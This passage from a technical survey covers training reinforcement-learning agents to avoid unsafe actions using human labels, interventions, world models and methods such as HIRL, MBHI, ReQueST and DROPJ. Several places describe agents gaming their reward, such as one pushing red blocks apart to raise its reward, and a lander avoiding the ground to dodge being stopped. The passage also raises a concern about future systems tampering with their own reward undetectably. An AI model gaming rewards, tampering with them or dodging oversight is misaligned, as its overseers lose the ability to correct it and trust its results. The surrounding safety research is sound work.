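Precision is the share of blocked actions that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe actions that the blocker caught. MPC data reduced the number of false alarms but did not improve average recall, which was 98% with it and 98.5% without it, although Prakash and colleagues claim an advantage in both precision and recall. Judging from the figures, about half of the test actions were unsafe, so a blocker that refused everything would have had about 50% precision and perfect recall. After 750 steps, the blocker with model-free data was hardly better than that.

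A balanced test like this makes any blocker's alarms look much more reliable than they would be where unsafe actions are rare. The blocker that learned from 1,000 steps of MPC data had a precision of 81%. If only one action in 166 were unsafe, as in Pong, and the blocker's error rates stayed the same, about 2.5% of its blocks would be justified. Rare hazards also make labels hard to collect.

The complete system did reduce harm. In Island Navigation, an ordinary policy-gradient agent entered the water 188 times during training without a blocker and 157 times with one. The agent that started from MPC runs entered it 100 times without a blocker and 22 times with one.

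MBHI, the method in *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), uses several dynamics models to imagine rollouts from the current state before every action. An ensemble of four blockers scores each imagined step. MBHI averages the scores over the blockers and the dynamics models, and takes the highest average along the rollout as the probability of a catastrophe. If this probability exceeds a threshold, an MPC controller chooses the action instead.

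Xu and colleagues showed the benefit in two versions of PuckWorld, where a puck has to reach a target without touching a barrier. In one version the puck can stop at once. In the other its top speed is 0.025 per step and its acceleration is at most 0.002, so it may need 13 steps to stop. They compared MBHI with a version of HIRL that had the same blockers and replacement controller but no imagined rollouts. This version of HIRL prevented collisions when the puck could stop at once but failed when it needed time to stop, while MBHI came close to zero collisions in both cases. MBHI's blocker only has to recognise the barrier, because the dynamics model predicts the puck's path far enough ahead to avoid it.

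This also made the labelling easier. People marked only contact with the obstacle, without working out when it had become unavoidable, and needed about 0.1 seconds per label. The oversight phase took about three hours for PuckWorld and a simulated arm, and five for a four-legged walker. To keep unsafe examples frequent, Xu and colleagues sometimes started the agent near the obstacle and hid the penalty for collisions, so that it wouldn't learn to avoid them too soon. This is sensible in a simulator but would be a bad idea on a real machine. They also concede that the designer must know in advance how long a rollout the task needs.

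### From blocking to taking over

Blocking works for video games because the experimenter can slow them down, but a person supervising a moving robot usually takes the controls instead. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes an early classifier by Hilleli and El-Yaniv, similar to the Blocker, that detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy learned from human demonstrations.

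*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes later methods that made more use of the takeover itself. HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over and trains the robot to copy the corrections. RLIF instead treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the timing of the takeover serves as the label and the corrections can be mediocre. HIL-SERL stores the corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. But the operator generally still has to watch, decide when to intervene and perform the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the first, with human takeover as a backstop. This is a more ambitious version of the Blocker.

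People sometimes take over from a robot when there is little danger. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), installers take over to stop a part from wedging or contact forces from escalating. Occasionally they also take over to steer the robot into a rare but low-risk situation, such as a slight misalignment near an opening, so that the data include a recovery from it. Labelling every takeover "unsafe" would mislabel these low-risk cases.

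Even a correct takeover label contains little information about the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a supervisor who stops a lunar lander when it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground altogether to avoid being stopped. An agent trained with their method, RIFT, which also penalises departures from an earlier policy that had already learned something about landing, learned to land.

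The absence of a takeover does not show that an action was safe. Pronovost and colleagues note that an action that triggers no takeover may still lead to states where one is unavoidable. An agent that learns from takeovers therefore has to predict future takeovers as well as immediate ones.

### Late labels and disagreement

People take over from a robot late because they get distracted, or because they see a small error and wait to find out whether the robot will correct it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) explains that if a driver grabs the wheel just before a robot car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid trees at the last moment but not how to stay on the road. In the paper's test with a simulated humanoid, HG-DAgger learned from data sets of equal size but different average delay. The policy trained on long delays failed about three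 times as often as the one trained on short delays.

The obvious repair is to label the steps before each takeover as bad. For short delays this works, but Zhu and colleagues found that labelling a whole window of 30 steps as bad gave poor results because it contained safe steps as well. They ask the supervisor for one more piece of information, namely how late the intervention was, on a four-point scale:

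1. The agent made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown.
2. It made a serious mistake that would lead to a crash within 10 steps, or wasted a clear opportunity.
3. It was in a critical state and needed immediate help.
4. It had crashed, or the supervisor could no longer prevent a crash.

A takeover at level 4 is a label from beyond the point of no return. To learn from such labels without blaming each step equally, Zhu and colleagues compare segments of behaviour. They assume that a supervisor with tolerance $\alpha$ intervenes when the cost accumulated over recent steps exceeds $\alpha$. Suppose segment $i$ ended in a takeover, segment $j$ did not, and the tolerance was at least as high for $i$ as for $j$. Then

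$$\sum_{t \in i} c(s_t,a_t) \;>\; \alpha_i \;\ge\; \alpha_j \;\ge\; \sum_{t \in j} c(s_t,a_t)$$

so segment $i$ must have the higher total cost. A network learns a cost for each step that agrees with many such comparisons. Steps that also occur in harmless segments end up with low costs, even if they sometimes come shortly before a takeover.

Comparisons show only which segment is worse, so the network also needs examples with specific cost values. The researchers add random noise to an expert's action and train the network to predict a cost equal to the size of the noise. In their highway simulator, 99% of drives ended in a collision or other driving failure without this step, and 34% did with it. The failure rate was 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for an earlier method that assumes prompt interventions. The gains were much smaller at a roundabout (24% against 30% for the next best method) and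 at an intersection (40% against 44%). The highway test had the most human data, with over 2,200 interventions.

The result depended on the supervisors answering honestly about delay. When the researchers replaced those answers with the tolerance they had asked the supervisors to aim for, failures on the highway rose from 34% to 58%.

The scale also helps with disagreement between annotators. Two people can watch the same drive and label it differently without either being mistaken, because one tolerates more than the other. If the data include each person's tolerance, the rule above uses only the comparisons that remain valid. Without that information, the program has to treat the difference as noise. Evidence on this is limited. Zhu and colleagues observe that most robotics research on human preferences replaces the people with a fixed scoring function, which is always consistent. Pronovost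 and colleagues also simulated their supervisors but added random errors and delays, and RIFT was more robust to both than RLIF.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

When a person blocks an action, nobody sees what the action would have done, a problem statisticians call censoring. Needless blocks look the same as necessary ones in the data, so the predictor learns both. If a Blocker kept training on its own decisions, it would get no evidence to correct its false alarms.

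Interventions also limit what the dynamics model can learn. When a supervisor replaces a dangerous action, the next recorded state is the result of the replacement. Good supervision therefore leaves very few examples of what dangerous actions do, although a planner needs to predict their effects to reject them. Late interventions leave more such examples, but only because the robot came closer to an accident.

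Zhu and colleagues' highway experiment gives a rough idea of how much censoring harms performance. They let the agent drive unsupervised in some additional runs and automatically gave every crash the highest delay level. Leaving these runs out raised the failure rate from 34% to 50%. The additional crashes did no damage because they happened in a simulator. For a real car, one alternative is to ask people about synthetic trajectories, which a world model generates without any driving.

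### Demonstrations, whole trajectories and vision-language models

An expert's demonstrations contain safety information even if nobody labels them. When a driver keeps taking a longer road although a shorter one is open, something is probably wrong with the shorter one. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning turns this into a calculation. In its usual form, it assumes that the reward $R$ is known and that the expert chooses among the permitted trajectories $\tau$ with a probability that grows with the reward:

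$$P(\tau) \propto \begin{cases} e^{R(\tau)} & \text{if } \tau \text{ violates no constraint} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The algorithm searches for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. If an unconstrained driver would take the short road 80% of the time, the probability that ten independent drives all avoid it is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million, so a hidden constraint is a much better explanation. But the same drives provide no evidence about whether a third road, longer than both, is also constrained, because the driver had no reason to take it anyway.

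The only label is that each complete demonstration was acceptable, and providing demonstrations takes the expert's time. The method goes wrong when the expert avoids something for a reason that the assumed reward leaves out, such as habit or a pleasant view. It also has no failures to learn from, so if the expert always keeps two metres away from a cliff, the data don't show whether one metre would have been safe.

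With trajectory-level feedback, a person watches a whole run and gives it one label instead of judging hundreds of steps separately. If the rule forbids any violation, a "safe" label means that every step was safe, but an "unsafe" label means only that at least one step broke the rule. Copying the "unsafe" label to every step of a 500-step run with one violation would produce 499 wrong labels.

Comparisons between shorter segments narrow down the location of the error, but they take many judgements. Zhu and colleagues report that an earlier study by Christiano and colleagues needed over 5,500 comparisons per policy for Atari games. In Zhu and colleagues' own highway test, a policy trained with 2,200 human comparisons failed in 83% of drives, hardly better than HG-DAgger. Training with a similar number of interventions with delay labels gave the 34% failure rate. One reason may be that an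 intervention at least marks where the trouble ended.

A vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, can replace the person for hazards that are easy to describe, such as sweets leaving the bag. Each answer costs little and labels one image or short clip. The model can't detect a hazard that the image doesn't show, or measure speed from a single frame. Measuring its accuracy on a particular hazard requires comparing its answers with human labels on many real examples of that hazard. Even if the model caught all of 300 independent examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level.

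### Widening the region believed safe

A robot can also collect data without a supervisor at every step if it starts with behaviour that is known to be safe and moves outwards gradually. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, work this out for systems with random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty wind. They describe each way of controlling the system by a few parameters $\theta$, for instance the directions in which the drone accelerates. The designer supplies a function $g$ that is negative in unsafe states, so labelling a recorded state is automatic. What the method has to learn is the safety level, the probability that the state $X_\theta(t)$ under control $\theta$ is safe at time $t$:

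$$s(\theta,t) = \mathbb{P}\big(g(X_\theta(t)) \ge 0\big)$$

The learning proceeds in rounds:

1. The system runs the current control many times and records the states it reaches.
2. From these, the method estimates how the states are distributed, how likely they are to be safe, and how likely the run is to end where the system can be reset for another run.
3. It fits smooth functions to the estimates. These give predictions $\hat{s}$ for controls it has not tried, with an uncertainty $\sigma$ that grows with the distance from the tested ones.
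4. It admits a control for a run of length $T$ only if $\hat{s}(\theta,t) - \beta\,\sigma(\theta,t) \ge 1-\varepsilon$ at all times up to $T$, and applies a similar test to the reset.
5. Among the admitted controls, it tries the one with the highest uncertainty next.

The number $\varepsilon$ is the accepted risk, and $\beta$ sets how much the method allows for error in its predictions. Each round shrinks the uncertainty around the tested control, which can bring some neighbouring controls above the limit. The method stops when no admitted control is very uncertain.

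Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every control they try meets the limit. The proof assumes that at least one control is known to be safe at the start, and that at least one is known to bring the system back to where a reset is possible. It also assumes that the distribution of states changes smoothly with the control, with time and across the state space. To choose $\beta$, the user needs an upper bound on how sharply the safety and reset probabilities can vary. If the bound is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, while one that is too high only slows the exploration. The researchers call these assumptions mild, and they may be for a drone in the wind. But the assumptions don't cover a cup that slips suddenly, and the researchers leave abrupt dynamics to future work.

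Another weakness of the guarantee is that it limits the probability of being unsafe only at each moment separately. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, up to 10% of runs may be outside the safe region at any given time. These can be different runs at different times, so more than 10% may leave the region at some point.

In their experiment, a simulated vehicle moved in a square with strong random disturbances in one area and had to return to the centre. A strict safety limit kept it to a small set of controls, because exploration can't cross a risky gap to reach safe controls on the other side. The researchers then tested the learned safety probabilities on 1,000 controls from the whole range. The mean squared error was 0.002 without a safety limit and 0.70 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An error of 0.70 is worse than always guessing 50%, which would give an error of at most 0.25. Most of the error probably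 comes from excessive caution, since this type of regression returns values near zero far from its data and so rates untested controls as unsafe. Overestimating risk is better than underestimating it in a safety predictor, but such a model is useful only inside the region it has explored.

### AnySafe: giving the constraint as an image

All the labels so far describe a constraint that stays the same after training. But a robot that clears a table may have to keep objects out of one corner today and collect them there tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint at run time with an image of the outcome to avoid.

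The world model's encoder turns this image into a latent state $z_c$. A state counts as a failure if it is similar enough to $z_c$. Similarity in the raw latent space proved a poor guide, because two images can resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with the hazard. So the researchers train a second small network, the failure projector, which maps $z$ and $z_c$ to new vectors $\tilde{z}$ and $\tilde{z}_c$ whose similarity reflects the relevant feature, such as the positions of the objects. The failure set is then

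$$\mathcal{F}_c = \{\, z : -\mathrm{sim}(\tilde{z}, \tilde{z}_c) \le \delta \,\}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and conformal calibration on labelled pairs of images sets the threshold $\delta$. The negative similarity takes the place of the margin $l$ in the discounted safety Bellman equation. During training, the program picks random images from the world model's own data and treats each as the constraint, so the value function $V(z; z_c)$ learns to handle many constraints at once.

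Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on 50 constraint images in a simulation with a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states, was 94.2%. A filter trained for one fixed constraint reached 96.5% on that constraint. They call the two comparable, which is fair for the backup policies. From 250 starting positions where safety was possible, AnySafe's policy kept the car safe in 92.4% of cases and the fixed filter's in 90.8%. However, the reported error rates imply that AnySafe classified about 8% of the unsafe states as safe, twice as many as the fixed filter. Without the failure projector, it classified 48% of them as safe.

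The researchers then used a real robot arm with a brush, which a person steered by remote control to sweep small objects across a table. They recorded 30 sweeps towards forbidden regions and replayed them with the filter on. Fewer than 2% of the resulting states were inside the failure set. For comparison, they trained three fixed filters for three regions and used whichever was closest to the constraint image. When the image showed a region between two of those three, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the fixed filters did.

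AnySafe's user provides only one image, but its developers needed many labels beforehand. For the robot arm, they trained the failure projector on 300 labelled trajectories and calibrated the threshold with 4,000 labelled images. A program could compute the similarity scores from the objects' pixel coordinates, but spilled coffee has no such coordinates, so someone would first have to decide how similar two spills are. AnySafe also assumes that the constraint image resembles something in the world model's training data, so a user can't yet tell the robot to avoid a kind of accident it has never recorded.

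## Labelling imagined behaviour before the agent acts

All the labels described so far come from recorded behaviour, so a machine has to enter or come close to a dangerous state before anyone can label it. With a dynamics model, a person can instead watch an imagined clip of a car leaving the road and mark it as unsafe, without damaging a real car.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method based on this idea, called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). Leike and Reddy (2019) say in a post about the method, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, that it can learn to detect unsafe states without visiting them. Whether that holds depends largely on where the dynamics model's training data comes from.

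### How ReQueST works

At the start, the agent doesn't know how the environment behaves, what earns reward or which states are unsafe. The user knows what is good and what is unsafe, but can answer only a limited number of questions. Training and deployment proceed as follows:

1. The agent acts in the training environment, at random in the original experiments. A program fits a generative model to the recorded trajectories, which consists of a model of initial states and a dynamics model.
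2. The program uses this model to synthesise trajectories for the user to judge.
3. The user labels each transition in them as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The program retrains an ensemble of four neural networks on all the labels so far. The ensemble serves as the reward model, a learned function that estimates the reward. The program then synthesises new trajectories, and the cycle continues until the user is satisfied with the reward model.
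5. The agent starts work, using MPC with the learned dynamics and the learned reward.

To synthesise a query, the program searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau), \qquad p_\phi(\tau) \propto p_\phi(s_0)\prod_{t} p_\phi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The acquisition score $J$ estimates how useful the user's labels for this trajectory would be. The likelihood $p_\phi(\tau)$ is high if the trajectory resembles what the real environment would produce. Ideally, $J$ would measure how much the labels improve the final agent, but this is impractical to compute for large, continuous environments. Reddy and colleagues instead use four substitutes and synthesise one query for each in every round. The last column describes the queries from the video game Car Racing.

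| Score favours | Purpose of the labels | Typical query in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Settle cases on which the four networks disagree | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Low predicted reward | Add unsafe examples, which ordinary driving rarely supplies | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
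| Novelty | Cover behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | The car stands still |

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the program favours realism over information. At $\lambda = 0$, the program can ignore the dynamics and show the agent jumping from one place to another. At $\lambda = \infty$, each state must be the one that the dynamics model predicts from the previous state, so the program can choose only the actions. In Car Racing, $\lambda = \infty$ worked best, and lower values produced clips that were hard to interpret.

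ReQueST has no separate cost or budget. The reward model multiplies the probability of each label by a fixed reward for that label and adds up the results:

$$\hat{R}(s,a,s') = \sum_{c\,\in\,\{\text{good, unsafe, neutral}\}} p_\theta(c\mid s,a,s')\,R_c$$

In a navigation task, the researchers set the rewards to 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. A transition with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe scores −0.1, which is below the neutral reward, so the planner would keep the agent still. In Car Racing, they used 10, −1 and 0 to keep the car from driving too cautiously, and the same probabilities give 8.9. The constants therefore determine how much danger the agent accepts, so the designer still has to choose a penalty in advance. A designer could avoid this by removing $p_\theta(\text{unsafe})$ from the sum and using it as a cost predictor.

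### The original experiments

Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, programs that label each transition according to the true reward. In the navigation task, a point moves around a square with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. The point starts in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, next to the trap, during the test.

Two comparison methods collected labels only for trajectories that the agent followed in the training environment. Those trajectories seldom came near the trap, so the reward models didn't learn about any unsafe states, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. The ReQueST reward model classified 100% of the unsafe states correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The agent's success rate was roughly 60% to 80%, according to the chart in Leike and Reddy's post, so it sometimes avoided the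 trap without reaching the goal.

Queries with high predicted reward also corrected a mistake early in training. The first demonstrations contained good states up and to the right of the starting point, so the reward model predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. The program therefore synthesised queries in the far corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral.

These results show less than they seem to, because the navigation experiment doesn't test a learned dynamics model. It used hand-written dynamics, set $\lambda$ to 0 and limited each query to one transition, from the start to any point on the map. In effect, each query requested a label for whether one location was dangerous. This tests the acquisition scores fairly, but hazards are easy to find when the program can depict every possible state correctly. ReQueST also had no advantage when the agent started from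 the same corner in training and in the test.

Car Racing, where the agent sees only images, is a more realistic test. The program learned a world model from recordings and generated 50-step clips starting from real states. In Leike and Reddy's chart, the ReQueST agent's reward peaks near 1,700, while the other methods stay below 1,000. Leaving out the queries with low predicted reward hurt performance more than leaving out any other kind of query.

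The world model was trained on random driving, in which the car often leaves the road. Reddy and colleagues concede that the agent may visit unsafe states while it collects this data. They argue that one dynamics model can be reused for many later tasks, so the harm is spread across all of them. They also suggest using safe expert demonstrations and records of past failures instead.

### A 3D test with people

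*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tests ReQueST with data entirely from people. The agent sees a simulated arena through first-person images of 96 by 72 pixels and has to eat three apples by moving close to them. The third apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. One version of the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off, and another has two red blocks that it must not touch. Both come in three sizes, and the smaller arenas leave less room for error.

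Twenty contractors spent eight hours each moving around these arenas and together produced about 15,000 trajectories. They were told to avoid the hazard but otherwise to go everywhere, look at everything from many angles and not concentrate on the apples. The dynamics model learned from these trajectories.

Contractors then judged imagined rollouts by sketching a reward curve for each 50-frame clip, with the curve's height giving the reward at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached the nearest visible apple and dropped straight to the minimum when the agent got too close to the edge or a block. The instructions allowed no other negative values. In the first round, people sketched rewards for 500 clips generated from random actions, which took eight person-hours. The program then used the resulting reward model to synthesise 200 clips with very high or very low predicted reward,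 which took another two person-hours to sketch.

To act, the agent generated 128 random 100-step action sequences. In each sequence it turned left or right for a random number of steps and then moved forward. It scored the sequences with a discount factor of 0.99, carried out the first 50 actions of the best one, and then planned again. An episode of 900 steps, about 15 seconds of play, took around 15 minutes to run on 50 machines.

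The comparison agent was R2D2, a standard model-free method, which received the true reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for each fall. In the arena without walls, it learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. With a penalty of 5 or 10 for each fall, it failed to learn the task. ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer violations, and all of those during training were mistakes by the contractors. However, the ReQueST agent ate only two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

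In the arena with the blocks, the model-free agent's reward depended on the distance between the blocks. It learned to push them apart, which kept its reward high, and hardly performed the task. ReQueST was the only method that could perform the task. Its reward came from sketches of what the agent could see, so moving the blocks did not increase it. ReQueST violated the constraint more often here because the blocks were hard to avoid in the small arenas.

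Rahtz and colleagues also tested whether ReQueST needs any unsafe data. They removed every trajectory that contained a violation, retrained the dynamics model, collected new sketches from its rollouts and retrained the reward model. The resulting agents were about as safe as those trained with the unsafe data included. This is the best evidence that an agent can learn to avoid an unsafe state that nobody visited.

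Another run used the original version's labels (good, unsafe and neutral) instead of sketches. The resulting agent could barely eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had few examples of success. A sketch, by contrast, gives a graded value whenever an apple is in view. The unsafe label was less of a problem because people could apply it whenever the agent came near a hazard.

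The researchers had no reliable way to judge a reward model in advance, so they chose its training settings by how well the agents performed in the actual arena. This step would not carry over to a real robot, because every such trial would mean running an unproven agent on it.

### What the argument assumes

The case for ReQueST depends on four assumptions: people can explore enough of the environment without causing accidents, the dynamics model depicts dangers faithfully even if its training data contain none, each danger has a recognisable zone around it, and people notice danger when they see it.

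Exploration worked in the arenas because many people with no special skill could share the task. Even so, some contractors stood idle or walked in a straight line for much of a recording, and others fell off the edge. Rahtz and colleagues doubt that the approach extends to tasks such as helicopter flight, which only a few experts can perform safely. Helicopters also behave differently in aerobatics than in ordinary flight, so the experts would have to demonstrate the aerobatic manoeuvres. Recording people doing their usual work would add no new risk, but skilled workers tend to stay well away from the limits the model needs to learn about.

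The agents in the filtered run stayed safe even though their dynamics model was trained without falls and had no data on what one looks like. They probably didn't need to predict a fall. Safe trajectories contain many views from near the edge, and the contractors gave the lowest possible value to any approach to it, so the planner avoided the edge whatever the model predicted beyond it. The run therefore doesn't show that a model can predict an accident it has never seen.

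The rollouts were often poor even for familiar scenes. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. Contractors were told to sketch a value of 0 when a clip was too blurred to make out, the same value as for looking at an empty wall. If an unfamiliar danger produces a blurred clip, it gets a neutral label, which does not steer the planner away from it. A separate "can't tell" label would at least distinguish these clips from neutral ones.

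In principle, people could also check the finished agent by running it inside the model before it acts for real, but Rahtz and colleagues say their models were not coherent or accurate enough for this. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots' world models, warns that imperfect dynamics and rewards can lead to unsafe actions. It recommends that physical robots keep a human supervisor with an emergency stop, however well they do in simulation.

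Rahtz and colleagues point out that a cliff has a recognisable danger zone around it, but a porcelain cup held over a stone floor does not. For the cup, they suggest training the model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalises to porcelain. They add that an agent may be safe without a warning zone if its reward keeps it close to good behaviour, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed. This doesn't help when the danger lies on the way to the goal, as it did with the red blocks.

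The assumption that people recognise danger is reasonable for falls and collisions. It is weaker for decisions whose effects take a long time to appear, such as Reddy and colleagues' examples of public transport systems and courses of drug treatment. Rahtz and colleagues worry about future systems that tamper with their own reward in ways that people can't detect. Labelling more imagined clips would not solve this, since the labellers would miss the tampering each time.

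### From labels to comparisons

Later researchers often ask people which of two clips they prefer, rather than having them label every step. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses pairs of segments from an existing database rather than imagined behaviour. This is safe, but it yields no labels for behaviour missing from the database. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) generates the pairs with a dynamics model, but leaves safety-critical tasks and a study with real users to future work.

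*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared asking about recorded segments with asking about rollouts from a model learned offline. The method that used rollouts, Sim-OPRL, reached better results with far fewer questions. One test simulated sepsis treatment, where nobody wants to try treatments on patients just to get labels. The rollouts had to be pessimistic, meaning that the model's uncertainty counts against a course of action.

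DROPJ is the most direct successor to ReQueST. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues introduced it in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* and studied it further in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026). DROPJ changes both how the clips are made and the feedback people give on them. The user plays Car Racing inside the world model and sometimes deliberately drives onto the grass. The program cuts these imagined drives into clips and shows them in pairs. The user labels each clip safe or unsafe, and picks the better one only if both are safe.

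Letting the user play saves a lot of time. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST with a real person, synthesising one 50-step clip took more than three minutes. Its best model needed 75 clips, so the person waited for about four hours and spent another 102 minutes labelling. With DROPJ, the user played ten episodes in five minutes and then answered 500 questions in about 66 minutes.

A person at the keyboard, however, produces only the dangers they think of. The researchers' comparison found a few kinds of situation that ReQueST had covered and the player had not. They regard these as rare cases that the agent needn't prioritise, but rare cases may matter most for safety, so their suggestion of adding a round or two of synthesised queries afterwards seems better.

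### What a stated reason adds

The reward model in DROPJ learns from a number $\mu$ attached to each pair. If only the first clip is safe, $\mu$ is 1. If both are safe and the user prefers the first, it is 0.75. If both are unsafe, or the user has no preference, it is 0.5. Preferences for the second clip get 0 and 0.25. The model treats $\mu$ as the probability that a person prefers the first clip, and assumes that this depends on the difference $\Delta$ between the total predicted rewards of the two clips:

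$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \text{so the best fit is } \Delta = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For $\mu = 0.75$, the best fit is a reward difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, between the two clips. For $\mu = 1$, no finite difference fits best, so training keeps increasing the gap between the rewards of the safe and the unsafe clip. Staying on the road can therefore give a clip a much larger advantage than the limited one it can get from a faster lap.

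Kazantzidis and colleagues compared this with plain preferences, where every clear choice gets a value of 0 or 1. The agent trained on plain preferences spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass and had an average return of 2,423. With reasons, the share of steps on the grass rounded to zero, and the average return fell to 2,097 because the car slowed down for bends. Each model drove only ten test episodes, but the difference in safety was statistically significant. Letting the user play had no such effect on its own. When the researchers combined it with the good, unsafe and neutral labels, the car left the road about as often as with ReQueST.

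The researchers present it as a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritise safety. Their proof shows that pairs with an unsafe clip influence the model more during training when its prediction is uncertain. This explains why the model would tend to prioritise safety but doesn't guarantee it, because the planner still adds up rewards, and enough progress along the track can outweigh a short trip across the grass. The single-hazard version also gives two unsafe clips the same value, even if one shows a wheel on the grass and the other a car spinning off the road.

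When there are several hazards, the user names the most serious one in the pair, and the designer gives each hazard its own weight. When Kazantzidis and colleagues lowered the weights for potholes and other cars from 1 to 0.98, the agent almost stopped driving on the grass but hit more potholes and cars. Judging by the formula, this may be because a weight of 0.98 limits the difference in reward to about 3.9, while a weight of 1 sets no limit. Lowering only the weight for cars made the agent hit more potholes too, because collisions knocked its car into them.

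### How good the model and the labels must be

Kazantzidis and colleagues trained their main world model for the basic game on 600 recorded drives. With only 25, the model could barely reproduce a bend, yet the agent trained with reasons still drove nearly as well and as safely as it had with 600. With 10, the agent could hardly drive at all. Changing the colour of either the grass or the road did little harm, but changing both did a lot of harm, probably because the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green.

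Wrong answers mattered mainly when a pair included an unsafe clip. The researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, and the agent still kept off the grass almost entirely. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the agent coped to some extent with an error rate of 10% but failed above 15%. When time to check labels is limited, people should therefore start with the clips that show a hazard.

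The researchers count no unsafe states during training for ReQueST or DROPJ, compared with roughly 50,000 steps on the grass for a model-free agent. This count excludes the earlier data collection for the world model, when they played the actual game hundreds of times and sometimes drove unsafely on purpose. They recommend including past failures or controlled accidents in the recordings, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers.

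## Training the cost predictor with the dynamics model

A team with recordings and safety labels can train the dynamics model and the cost predictor together or one after the other. In joint training, the safety labels influence which information the encoder keeps from each image. In separate training, the team finishes training the encoder and dynamics model first, so the cost predictor can use only the information the encoder kept.

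### One loss for the whole model

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added a cost predictor to DreamerV3 and trained every part of the world model by minimising a single loss:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big( &-\beta_o \ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \beta_r \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \beta_c \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\ &+ \alpha_p\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}(z_t)\,\|\,\hat z_t\big) + \alpha_q\, \mathrm{KL}\big(z_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(\hat z_t)\big)\Big)\end{aligned}$$

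At step $t$, the recording contains the image $o_t$, the reward $r_t$ and the cost $c_t$. The model has a memory $h_t$, and the encoder produces the latent state $z_t$ from the image. The model's prediction of that latent state before it receives the image is $\hat z_t$.

The terms in the first line are small when the model gives a high probability to the recorded image, reward and cost. The terms in the second line make the latent states consistent using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The stop-gradient operator sg holds a quantity fixed when gradients are computed. The term weighted by $\alpha_p$ therefore trains the dynamics model to predict what the encoder will produce, while the term weighted by $\alpha_q$ trains the encoder to produce latent states that are easy to predict. Huang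 and colleagues set the three $\beta$ weights to 1, $\alpha_p$ to 0.5 and $\alpha_q$ to 0.1.

In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues switch off a KL term whenever it is already small, so that training concentrates on the predictions. *VLM-SAFE* (2025), a method for autonomous driving, does the same and gives its world model two safety outputs, the cost and the probability that the situation is safe.

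The cost term affects the encoder because training adjusts every parameter that contributes to the cost prediction. Suppose a puddle covers 3 by 3 pixels of a 64 by 64 colour image. It accounts for 27 of 12,288 numbers, so dropping it hardly increases the image term. But if the puddle determines whether the robot slips, a model without it can only guess. A guess of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss at that step, while a correct prediction with 99% confidence adds 0.01, so the encoder can lower the loss by keeping the puddle. The $\alpha_q$ term can have the opposite effect, because it rewards the encoder for dropping anything hard to predict, such as a pedestrian who might step off the kerb at any moment.

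Objectives that share an encoder can also interfere with each other. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its shared encoder to support predictions of the next latent state, the reward and the cost. It uses stop-gradients to prevent the losses that align this part of the system with the policy from changing the encoder directly.

### Losses for the cost predictor

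For labels that are either safe or unsafe, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, here with a weight for each class:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{y_i} \ln p_i$$

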